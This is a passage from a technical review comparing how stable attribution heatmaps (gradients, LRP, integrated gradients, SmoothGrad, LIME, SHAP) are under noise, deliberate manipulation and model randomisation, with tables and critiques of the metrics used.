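On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the input direction that changes the heatmap fastest is nearly at right angles to the one that changes the class score fastest. An attacker can therefore change the heatmap without much effect on the prediction.

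Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also searched for bad cases, but with fewer attempts. They compared gradient-based methods and LRP-ε with three methods that need only the model's outputs. Occlusion covers parts of the input and records the effect, LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. On 100 handwritten digits, they allowed 200 evaluations per search, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. The heatmaps from all the methods changed substantially, LIME's most of all. They concluded that methods that perturb the input are less stable than gradient-based ones.

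A search of 200 evaluations over 784 pixels can easily miss the worst case, so the estimates are only lower limits. LIME and SHAP had smaller budgets, but that cannot explain their poor results, because fewer attempts tend to find smaller changes. But LIME draws random samples, so two runs on the same image can differ. Dividing that difference by a tiny distance between inputs makes the ratio very large even if the model is smooth.

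For photographs, the search was too slow to repeat many times, so there are only examples. In one, a residual network gave the class "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for a version that looks the same, but the gradient maps were clearly different.

### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested a change that has no effect on the prediction. They added a fixed vector $m$ to every input and corrected the biases of the first layer to compensate:

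$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

The activations, the output and the gradient then stay the same. The network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and recognised handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1 in the original version and from −1 to 0 in the shifted version.

Plain gradient heatmaps did not change, but gradient × input heatmaps did. For example, $f = \max(0, 2x_1 + x_2)$ at the input (1, 0) has gradient × input scores of 2 and 0. If we subtract 1 from both pixels and add a bias of 3 inside the max to compensate, the input becomes (0, −1) and the output is still 2, but the scores become 0 and −1, and the bias contributes the remaining 3. The first heatmap shows only the first pixel supporting the output, while the second shows only the second pixel opposing it.

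The heatmaps from LRP with a zero reference point and integrated gradients with a zero baseline also changed. The integrated gradients heatmaps did not change when Kindermans and colleagues used the darkest pixel value in the data as the baseline, because that value moves with the shift. They then made $m$ a checkerboard instead of a uniform shift, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps for every baseline they tried. With a suitable $m$, they could also make gradient × input heatmaps show a hand-drawn cat on top of a digit.

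This experiment concerns what counts as zero, although it is often grouped with the ones on small perturbations. Gradient × input compares the digit with whatever zero encodes, which is black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one. Integrated gradients would give the same scores for any $m$ if its baseline were also shifted by $m$, because the scores depend only on the difference between input and baseline and on gradients that are the same in both networks. In practice, a preprocessing step such as subtracting the average image can change the heatmap without changing any predictions.

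### Why the gradient can turn so quickly

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further than Ghorbani and colleagues and made one image produce the heatmap of another. They started from an image $x$ and a target heatmap $R^t$, and adjusted a copy $\tilde x$ to minimise

$$\lVert R(\tilde x) - R^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(\tilde x) - g(x)\rVert^2$$

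where $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ (unrelated to LRP-γ) sets how strongly the search protects it. They ran this on VGG-16 with 100 pairs of images for each of six methods, including gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP. In one case, a picture of a dog got the heatmap of a cat. The altered images looked almost identical to the originals, every predicted class stayed the same, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. Similar attacks worked on three other image networks.

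The version of LRP in this experiment used the positive-only rule in all layers except the first, which used a separate rule for pixels. The positive-only rule cannot make absolute relevance grow, but the attack still reproduced the target heatmaps.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result for plain gradients by looking at the surface of all inputs with the same output. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so the more sharply the surface curves, the more the gradient turns as the input moves along it. On a circle of radius $r$, moving a distance $s$ turns the perpendicular by $s/r$ radians. With a radius of 0.01, a step of 0.01 turns it by about 57 degrees.

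A surface in many dimensions has several such curvatures at each point, which mathematicians call the principal curvatures. Let $n$ be the gradient scaled to length 1 and $\lambda_{\max}$ the principal curvature of largest size in the neighbourhood. Then for two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with the same output,

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

where $d$ is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. This path can be much longer than the straight line, so two images that are close together may still have very different gradients. The constant $C$ depends on the weights, and $\beta$ is the sharpness of a smooth replacement for ReLU called softplus:

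$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac1\beta \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

Softplus approaches ReLU as $\beta$ goes to infinity, so the bound gives no limit for ReLU itself. The surfaces of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the gradient changes direction abruptly.

The proof bounds the slopes by multiplying the layers' weight norms, which can greatly overstate the growth in a deep network, so the inequality is more useful for showing which factors matter than for calculating how far a real heatmap can move. It also covers only the gradient's direction. In the two-layer network, the gradient turns by 3 degrees when the second neuron switches off, but its length falls from 255 to 135. Scaling the gradient to length 1 removes most of this change.

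### Explaining a smoother network

Because the bound is proportional to $\beta$, Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing every ReLU with softplus at a small $\beta$, but only to compute the heatmap. The original network still makes the prediction. A $\beta$ of around 1 worked well in their tests.

A ReLU neuron's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, while a softplus neuron's slope rises gradually, as $1/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$. If both hidden neurons of the two-layer network use softplus with $\beta = 1$, the gradient × input scores at the old border are about 144 and −125. A step of 0.001 in $x_1$ changes them by at most 0.12, compared with 90 for ReLU.

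On VGG-16, lowering $\beta$ recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated images for every method tested. Dombrowski and colleagues also attacked the smoothed heatmaps. These attacks came less close to their targets, and the changes to the images were about as visible as before or slightly more visible. Smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass. For a single neuron, they prove that smoothing is equivalent to averaging the ReLU gradient over a particular kind of random noise. SmoothGrad similarly averages gradients over 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input.

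After smoothing, the heatmap explains a different function. At the border, the smoothed two-layer network outputs 16.0 and the original outputs 21.1. In deep networks the difference can accumulate, because softplus turns an input of zero into a positive number. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) notes that stacking softplus functions makes this offset grow without limit. With $\beta = 1$, zero becomes $\ln 2$ after one function and $\ln(n+1)$ after $n$. The paper proposes a centred softplus to correct for this.

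Too much smoothing also removes information. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the slope of each neuron stops depending on the input, and the gradient becomes the same for every image. In the two-layer network, the gradient approaches (90.5, −90) at every input. Dombrowski and colleagues observed that gradient maps become more like those of positive-only LRP as $\beta$ falls. This is an improvement but also a concern, because positive-only heatmaps are almost the same for different classes. The experiments measured resistance to manipulation and did not test whether the smoothed heatmaps still distinguish between classes.

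### Which methods rank as stable?

*Playing the Network Backward* provides the broadest recent comparison. It computes MaxS for three networks on the same 200 ImageNet photographs. The table shows a selection of methods, and lower numbers mean more stable heatmaps. Each method with adjustable settings uses the ones that located objects best on separate images, except LRP-αβ, which uses fixed settings.

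| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.212 | 1.448 | 1.290 |
| LRP-ε | 1.173 | 1.246 | 0.486 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.132 | 1.203 | 1.090 |
| SHAP | 0.994 | 0.924 | 0.897 |
| LIME | 0.848 | 0.916 | 0.937 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.641 | 0.735 | 0.597 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.551 | 0.708 | 0.166 |
| LRP-γ | 0.515 | 0.633 | 0.300 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.292 | not tested |

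The eight methods tested on all three networks rank in the same order of stability on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. On the transformer, ViT-B/16, LRP-ε moves from seventh place to third, and otherwise only neighbouring methods swap places. The ranking is therefore fairly consistent for image classifiers under random noise, with LRP-γ, LRP-αβ and SmoothGrad considerably more stable than plain gradients and integrated gradients. Grad-CAM is even more stable on the two convolutional networks, probably because its heatmaps are enlarged from a coarse grid and contain little fine detail.

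The gradient's heatmaps are very unstable in absolute terms, changing on average by 0.92 to 1.07 times their length over the 50 noise patterns, depending on the network. Two unrelated heatmaps of random static, with equal lengths and normally distributed values, would differ by about 0.85 times their length once the signs are removed. The comparison is rough because real gradient heatmaps contain more extreme values, but it suggests that little of the pattern survives the noise.

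Despite its name, MaxS is a poor measure of the worst case. For every method in the table, the largest of the 50 changes was only about 1.2 to 1.4 times the average, whereas the worst perturbation in the single-neuron model was 388 times as effective as a typical random one.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, measure average changes instead. Their Explanation Reliability Index, published in February 2026, has several components, and the one for input noise is

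$$\text{ERI-S}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}, \qquad \Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[d\big(R(x),\, R(x + \delta)\big)\big]$$

where $\delta$ is slight random noise and $d$ is a distance between heatmaps. An index of 1 means that the heatmap does not change. With an ordinary, unscaled distance, the index depends on the units of the output. The jump of 127 in the two-layer network gives an index of 0.008, but if the output were in thousands, the same jump would give 0.89.

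Possibly for this reason, the results for integrated gradients differ widely between datasets. On brain recordings, motion-sensor data and Norwegian electricity demand, the drift $\Delta$ was close to 1, which gives an index of about 0.5. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the drift was only 0.008, which gives an index of 0.992. Sengupta and colleagues warn that drifts for images are not directly comparable with the others. They also repeated the calculation with three different distances, and the ranking of the methods stayed nearly the same.

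The drift table needs some caution. It lists a drift of −0.29 for SHAP under changes to the model, which is impossible under the paper's definition of drift. MCIR, a dependence measure, ranks first with zero drift throughout, but its drift is zero by construction, so the ranking is not an experimental result. A constant heatmap also gets a perfect index. In a test that used only the features each method ranked highest, the features from the constant heatmap explained none of the variation in the target ($R^2$ of about 0), while those from gradient × input reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 despite that method's larger drift.

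The older and newer studies agree on some points. Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients harder to attack than plain gradients or DeepLIFT. Of the three, it has the lowest MaxS on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, though the margin on VGG-16 is small. SHAP drifts less than integrated gradients on all three of Sengupta and colleagues' non-image datasets and has a lower MaxS on all three image networks, but the two studies estimate Shapley values with different algorithms.

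Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found gradient-based methods more stable than LIME and SHAP, but when measured by MaxS, both LIME and SHAP were more stable than the plain gradient on every network. Their 2018 estimate divides unscaled changes in the heatmap by the distance between inputs, which penalises methods with random sampling or large scores. MaxS scales the heatmaps and does not divide by distance. The two studies also used different images and models, so both rankings may be correct for their own measures.

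A method's high stability rank under random noise is only weak evidence that it resists deliberate attacks. LRP-γ and LRP-αβ are among the most stable methods in the MaxS table, but Dombrowski and colleagues could make the closely related positive-only rule produce almost any heatmap they chose.

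## Do averaging and smoother training make heatmaps more stable?

In the MaxS comparison, SmoothGrad was much more stable than the plain gradient, although it also uses only gradients. The improvement comes from averaging them over noisy copies of the input. Another approach is to keep the same attribution method and train a network whose gradients change more slowly.

### What SmoothGrad averages

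The method, which *SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced, makes $m$ copies of an image and adds fresh random noise to every pixel value of each copy. It then computes the gradient for each copy and takes the mean:

$$R(x) = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla f(x+\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), SmoothGrad's inventors chose a noise level σ between 10% and 20% of the difference between the image's largest and smallest pixel values.

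As $m$ grows, the mean approaches the gradient of a smoothed network, whose output at $x$ is the average of $f$ over the noisy copies. For example, the slope of the classifier with the small ripple, $f(x) = 4x - 2 + 0.01\,T^{(10)}(x)$, switches between 14.24 and −6.24 about every thousandth of a unit. Noise with σ = 0.1 spreads the copies over hundreds of these pieces, so each copy is about equally likely to have either slope. The mean therefore approaches 4, the slope of the trend that decides almost all the classifications.

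This works only if the values keep their signs when averaged. Averaging absolute values would give 10.24, which mostly reflects the ripple. Sarpong and Commey point out that a map of averaged absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. They add that SmoothGrad typically loses completeness.

The gradient of the smoothed network cannot jump. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) uses a classical result that limits the gradient's rate of change to about 0.8 times $f$'s steepest slope divided by σ. In the example, a step of 0.001 can change the smoothed slope by at most 0.11, while the original slope can jump by 20.48.

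More noise therefore makes the map steadier, but the map then describes a function further from the original. In *NoiseGrad* (2021), Bykov, Hedström and colleagues found that noise at the recommended level pushes images across the decision boundary and significantly lowers the network's accuracy. They suspect that SmoothGrad works partly because it picks up gradients from the steep region around that boundary. If so, some of the heatmap describes images that the network would classify differently. Noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining graininess to such values and puts their share as high as 12.6%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends keeping the noisy copies within the valid range.

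Bykov and colleagues propose NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the weights instead. It multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1 and averages the heatmaps of the resulting networks. They compared it with SmoothGrad on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs. The largest change in the heatmap under small perturbations fell from 0.076 for the plain gradient to 0.059 with SmoothGrad, 0.022 with NoiseGrad and 0.015 with both. Faithfulness rose from 0.341 to 0.370, a small gain relative to the standard deviation of about 0.15.

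### How many copies are enough?

If the maps' scores have independent random errors, each with standard deviation $s$, the variances add, so the sum of $m$ scores has variance $ms^2$. Dividing the sum by $m$ divides its variance by $m^2$, so the mean has variance $s^2/m$ and standard deviation $s/\sqrt m$. Halving that standard deviation therefore takes four times as many maps.

In the ripple example, $s$ is 10.24, so a mean over 50 copies is typically within about 1.4 of the true value of 4. It has the wrong sign in 0.3% of runs, compared with half of runs for a single gradient. Two runs with 50 copies each still typically differ by about 2 on the same input. A small step can move the long-run mean by only 0.11, so most of the remaining instability here is random error.

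Hoeffding's inequality, solved for the tolerance $t$ on a score with range $r$, is

$$t = r\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 50 copies and a 5% chance of failure, $t$ is 0.19 times the range. For the ripple, the range is 20.48, so the tolerance $t$ is 3.9, just small enough to rule out the wrong sign. This tolerance applies to a single score. Covering all 150,528 scores of a colour image with the same overall chance of failure takes about 4.2 times as many copies, because δ has to be divided by the number of scores.

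The number of copies needed depends on the ratio $r/t$. If every score is a thousand times larger, a fixed tolerance requires a million times as many copies. But a user who only looks at the pattern can accept a tolerance a thousand times larger, which leaves the number of copies unchanged.

### How much of LRP's advantage is scale?

Binder and colleagues used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set to measure how quickly averaged heatmaps settle. They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-V2-S, and one transformer, Swin-V2-Tiny. They altered each image with either Gaussian noise or random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. For each image, they computed two separate averages of 25, 50 or 100 heatmaps and measured the distance between them.

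They then divided the median distance for a gradient-based method by the median distance for an LRP rule. A ratio above 1 means the LRP average was more stable. They calculated every ratio twice, once with the unscaled averages and once after scaling each average to length 1. The table shows the ratios for gradient × input with 25 copies.

| Network | LRP rule | Noise, unscaled | Noise, scaled | Colour, unscaled | Colour, scaled |
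|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | β = 0 | 337 | 5.4 | 819 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 | β = 1 | 52 | 2.4 | 127 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | β = 0 | 1,479 | 6.5 | 2,883 | 2.3 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | β = 1 | 452 | 2.6 | 881 | 0.9 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | β = 0 | 11,461 | 6.5 | 37,989 | 3.0 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | β = 1 | 1,575 | 2.9 | 5,210 | 1.3 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | γ = 100 | 686 | 0.8 | 2,150 | 0.3 |

Most of LRP's advantage is a difference in scale. Scaling the averages to equal length removes a factor of about 60 in the first row and, for colour changes, a factor of more than 12,000 in the row for Swin-V2-Tiny with β = 0. The unscaled ratios are relevant when adding up scores in fixed units, and the scaled ratios when viewing a picture whose colours adjust to the largest score. After scaling, LRP still does better in most cases, by a factor of up to 8.7, but on Swin-V2-Tiny, LRP-γ settles more slowly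 than gradient × input in every test.

For gradient × input on ResNet-50 with noise and β = 0, the unscaled ratio is 337 or 338 at all three values of $m$, as expected if both errors fall as $1/\sqrt m$. The scaled ratio rises from 5.4 at $m = 25$ copies to 8.0 at 100. A likely reason is that two averages consisting mostly of random error stay about $\sqrt2$ apart after scaling, however small the error itself becomes. A rough fit to these numbers suggests that random error made up about 70% of the squared length of the gradient × input average at 25 copies, and still about 40% at 100. By this estimate, the usual few dozen copies are too few for noise of this strength.

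The rule that settles best, β = 0, is the positive-only rule, whose maps barely depend on the class. The two LRP-γ settings, γ = 100 and γ = 1,000, are also close to that rule and far above the values of 0.04 to 0.3 that worked best for Maess and colleagues. The experiment supports using fewer copies with these rules, but it does not show that their heatmaps are better, since a map that ignored the image altogether would settle after one copy.

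### What integrated gradients averages, and why it can still jump

Integrated gradients also averages many gradients, but it computes them all at points on the straight line between the baseline and the input. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient is constant along the line from the zero input. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients therefore averages identical gradients and returns gradient × input, so its scores in the two-layer network make the same jump when the second hidden neuron switches off.

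With biases or a different baseline, the gradients along the line vary and some of their fluctuations cancel. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit for a single smooth neuron, $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$. With baseline $u$, a shift of the input from $x$ to $x'$ changes the map by at most

$$\left(\sup|H'|\,\lVert w\rVert + \tfrac12 \sup|H''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x-u\rVert\right)\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

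The same calculation for gradient × input, with $u = 0$, gives this expression without the factor ½. Integrated gradients has the factor because moving the input moves the points along the line by only half as much on average. So for this neuron, integrated gradients halves the part of the limit that comes from curvature and leaves the rest unchanged. The slope of ReLU jumps, so $\sup|H''|$ is infinite and the limit does not guarantee stability.

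### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

Myana and colleagues change how each step along the line distributes its share of the output. If the output changes by $\delta f^{(k)}$ at step $k$ and the slopes there are $g_i$, feature $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

The weights at each step are positive and add up to 1, so the method is complete, and the absolute relevance cannot exceed the total movement of the output along the line. A small temperature τ gives all the relevance to the features with the steepest slopes and makes the map unstable, while a large τ gives every feature the same share. Myana and colleagues split the change in a heatmap into a part that follows the model's output and a part that comes from shifting weights, and show that their bound on the second part falls as $1/\tau$. The theory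 does not determine the best τ, but in their tests faithfulness and localisation peaked at intermediate values, and they chose τ = 3.

They compared the method with others on ImageNet photographs, adding 50 random perturbations that changed each pixel value by up to 0.1. The table lists the largest change in the unscaled map and, separately, the largest relative change in the map divided by the relative change in the input. Blur IG moves from a blurred image to the sharp one, and IDGI uses weights proportional to $g_i^2$.

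| Method | ResNet101, change | ResNet101, relative | ViT-Base, change | ViT-Base, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 | 0.468 | 20.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 | 0.045 | 12.5 |
| Blur IG | 0.175 | 12.5 | 0.065 | 7.1 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 | 0.009 | 15.9 |
| Entropy-regularised | 0.00009 | 1.1 | 0.0003 | 4.9 |

The main result is an average improvement in stability of about 47 times over the next-best method. On the relative measure alone, the improvement on ImageNet is 1.4 to 13 times, depending on the network. But with a ViT-B network on a dataset of cats and dogs, the new method has the worst relative score of all six methods, 26.0.

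Even the relative measure may make the method look more stable than it is, because its maps appear to be almost constant. When τ = 3, a pixel value with a slope of 0.1 gets a weight only 0.3% larger than one with a slope of zero. The paper's noise estimate for ResNet101 corresponds to variation of about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ between neighbouring pixels, while an equal share of an output of 1 would be about $7 \times 10^{-6}$ per pixel value, more than a thousand times as much. Plots and localisation tests stretch the map to the range from 0 to 1, which makes the faint pattern visible, but the stability measures include the large constant part. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes another variant of integrated gradients, scales each map to length 1 before measuring its sensitivity. That removes differences in size, but removing the constant part would also require subtracting each map's mean.

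This would also explain why the new method was hardly more faithful than the strongest older ones, with an average lead of 0.44%. For small $g_i^2/\tau$, the weights are approximately

$$w_i \approx \frac1N\left(1 + \frac{g_i^2 - \overline{g^2}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of features and $\overline{g^2}$ the mean squared slope. The variable part ranks features by their squared slopes, as IDGI does, and the faithfulness tests use only the ranking. Squaring also discards the sign of the slope. In the two-layer network at (1, 1), the method with τ = 3 gives scores of 1 and 0, the same as the positive-only rule.

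### Training a smoother network

Smoothing only the explanation means that the heatmap describes a different function from the one that makes the prediction. Mehrpanah and colleagues count SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LRP among the methods that use a smoother surrogate in this way. If the network itself is trained to be smoother, the heatmap describes the function that makes the predictions, but those predictions can be worse.

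Adversarial training is the best-known way to do this. For each training image, the program searches for the small perturbation that increases the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image. Bhusal and colleagues tested it on small pictures of clothing (FMNIST), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also trained a version in which a smoothing block near the input blurs the network's internal feature maps and adds the result to the originals.

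| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity of gradient map | Relative output stability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| FMNIST | adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| FMNIST | adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
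| CIFAR-10 | adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette | adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette | adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

The gradient maps kept their structure better under random noise after adversarial training, and better still with the smoothing block. But adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the first two datasets and 26 on ImageNette, or 30 with smoothing. That is a lot of accuracy to lose for a more stable heatmap, unless the user also needs resistance to attacks.

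Relative output stability divides the relative change in the heatmap by the change in the logits. This score got worse with adversarial training on all three datasets, which Bhusal and colleagues interpret as explanations fluctuating while the output stays nearly the same. But adversarial training is designed to make the outputs change less, which shrinks the denominator. If the logits change half as much and the heatmap changes 10% less, the score gets 80% worse even though the heatmap is steadier. The result is therefore ambiguous unless the two changes are reported separately.

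Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate the gradient maps from 1 to 5. The mean ratings for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision were 2.1 for ordinary training, 3.0 for adversarial training and 3.3 with smoothing. Participants often called the adversarial maps "sharper but incomplete", meaning that they missed structure around the object, not that their scores failed to add up. The students couldn't check whether the network used the missing structure, so their ratings measure how convincing the maps look.

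### Penalising steepness or curvature

One can also add a penalty to the training loss. For the single smooth neuron, Bhusal and colleagues show that between two inputs, the gradient changes by at most $\sup|H''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2$ times their distance. A curvature penalty reduces such changes directly. Penalising only the gradient's size is not enough, because small gradients can shatter too.

Katende (2026) overlooks this distinction in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*. The paper's main theorem states that limiting the network's largest slopes also limits how fast its attributions change. But the proof shows only that the outputs change slowly, and then applies the same argument to the gradient.

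The experimental evidence is more encouraging but limited. With a penalty on the network's singular values, the distance between the distributions of attributions before and after perturbation fell from 220 to 51 on CIFAR-10 and from 47 to 14 on CIFAR-100. But such a penalty tends to shrink the gradients, which alone could account for most of the improvement. The paper calls its distance "Fréchet-like", and the standard Fréchet distance grows with the square of the scores, so halving every gradient would cut it to a quarter without changing the pattern. Katende reports no accuracies for the two models and finds only weak correlations between the spectral measures and the instability of individual heatmaps.

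### What a certificate guarantees

Every stability score above comes from a limited number of trial perturbations. A certificate covers all perturbations up to a stated size. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide one for individual pixels. It works with any attribution method, in four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and compute a heatmap for each.
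2. In each heatmap, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. For each pixel, count how often it gets each mark.
4. Certify the pixel's mark if its probability exceeds a threshold τ of at least one half, and otherwise abstain.

The certified radius is $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee holds because a small shift in the centre of Gaussian noise can change the probability of any event only by a limited amount. If a pixel is important in more than a fraction τ of the noisy copies, it stays important in the majority of them for every shift shorter than $R$. Since the program estimates the probabilities from samples, the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

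The radius is small for photographs. It is 0.135 when σ = 0.2, τ = 0.75 and pixel values range from 0 to 1. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by one brightness level out of 255 moves the image by 1.52, about 11 times the radius. The changes of up to 8 levels that Ghorbani and colleagues used can be about 90 times the radius. Raising τ to 0.99 increases the radius to 0.47 but leaves more pixels uncertified.

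The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original heatmap. It also doesn't cover how large a score is or whether the pixel matters to the model. For example, a method that ranked the pixels the same way for every image would have every pixel certified. Anani and colleagues therefore tested localisation and faithfulness as well. Among 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, they found the best balance with LRP and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the effects. Earlier certificates gave one number for the whole image, such as the minimum overlap between the highest-ranked pixels before and after a perturbation.

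*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) instead certifies that the prediction from the selected features stays the same when the model sees a few more features. An older method requires a smoothed classifier and, with heavy smoothing, can certify this for at most two additional features. The newer guarantee allows the prediction to change in a small share of cases. By this measure, LIME and SHAP were more stable than gradient-based methods on images.

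## How much do heatmaps change when the model changes?

A heatmap should change when the network computes a different function, but not when the network changes in ways that leave the function the same. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change any of the network's outputs. The gradient × input scores also stay the same, but the R-LRP scores change.

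To judge how a heatmap responds, one therefore has to know how much the function changed. The best-known test leaves this out.

### Randomising a network from the top down

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the model at all. They replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers and computed a new heatmap for the same image. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until they had replaced all the learned weights. In Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original, using rank correlations and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

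Plain gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but those from guided backpropagation looked the same even when the whole network was random. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, failed in the same way.

With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the bird in one photograph stayed visible in the heatmap after several steps of randomization. The rank correlation of the scores' absolute values also stayed high, but the correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

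Multiplying by the input is enough to explain this. Suppose a fifth of the pixels in an image of a digit have the value 1 and the rest are 0, and we multiply the image by each of two unrelated random gradients. Both products are zero on the background, so if we rank pixels by absolute value, the digit's pixels fill the top fifth of both rankings. The rank correlation is then 0.98, but it is zero if we keep the signs.

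Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training examples. Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps again differed from those of normally trained networks, while guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. The output of an edge detector, which uses no model, closely resembled some of the heatmaps. Neat tracing of the object is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap reflects the model.

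### Good at one test, poor at the other

Researchers later used the test to rank attribution methods and discard those with low scores. Binder, Weber and colleagues object to this use in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They compared the test with an occlusion test on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The occlusion test replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy and recorded how far the class probability fell.

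Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on the occlusion test.

The gap shows that the two tests measure different things, but not which is the better guide. Blurring alters a patch full of edges more than a patch of clear sky, so this occlusion test may favour heatmaps that trace edges. Including an edge detector in the comparison would have shown how large that effect is. Binder and colleagues themselves call occlusion imperfect, partly because its results depend on how one alters the images. Their case against the randomisation test rests mainly on two theoretical arguments.

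### Why noise gets the best score

SSIM compares patches $A$ and $B$ from the same place in two heatmaps. Binder and colleagues analyse it in the form

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{C_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{C_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{C_2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{C_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m$ stands for a patch's average score, $v$ for its variance, $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$ for the covariance of the two patches, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ for small constants. The theorem concerns patches with given averages and a covariance that is not negative. Among these, the absolute value of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, and that minimum is at most

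$$\frac{C_2}{C_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

The first fraction does not contain the covariance, and its size never exceeds 1. The second grows with the covariance, so it is smallest when the covariance is zero. With $C_2 = 0.0009$, the usual choice for values between 0 and 1, and variances of 0.05, the limit is about 0.009, while identical heatmaps score 1. Low similarity counts as good in this test, and fresh random noise has an expected covariance of zero with any other heatmap. A method that returned noise, ignoring both the image and the network, would therefore get almost the best possible score.

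Binder and colleagues prove that rank correlation has a similar weakness, as does the mean squared difference between heatmaps scaled to the same average square. For uncorrelated heatmaps with averages near zero, that difference is 2. Some methods that do well on the test, including the gradient and integrated gradients, came close to 2 in the experiments.

Even a partly noisy heatmap can benefit from noise in the randomisation test. Suppose a fixed pattern accounts for 20% of the heatmap's variance and noise for the other 80%. If randomising the network replaces the noise with independent noise but leaves the pattern unchanged, the correlation between the old and new heatmaps is 0.2, which looks like a strong response. A noise-free heatmap with the same pattern would have a correlation of 1 and fail. Where gradients have shattered, gradient heatmaps resemble the noisy case, so the test is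 biased in their favour.

In the conference version of the paper, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) also warn that tuning a method's settings based on this test may favor the noisier ones.

### What random upper layers leave intact

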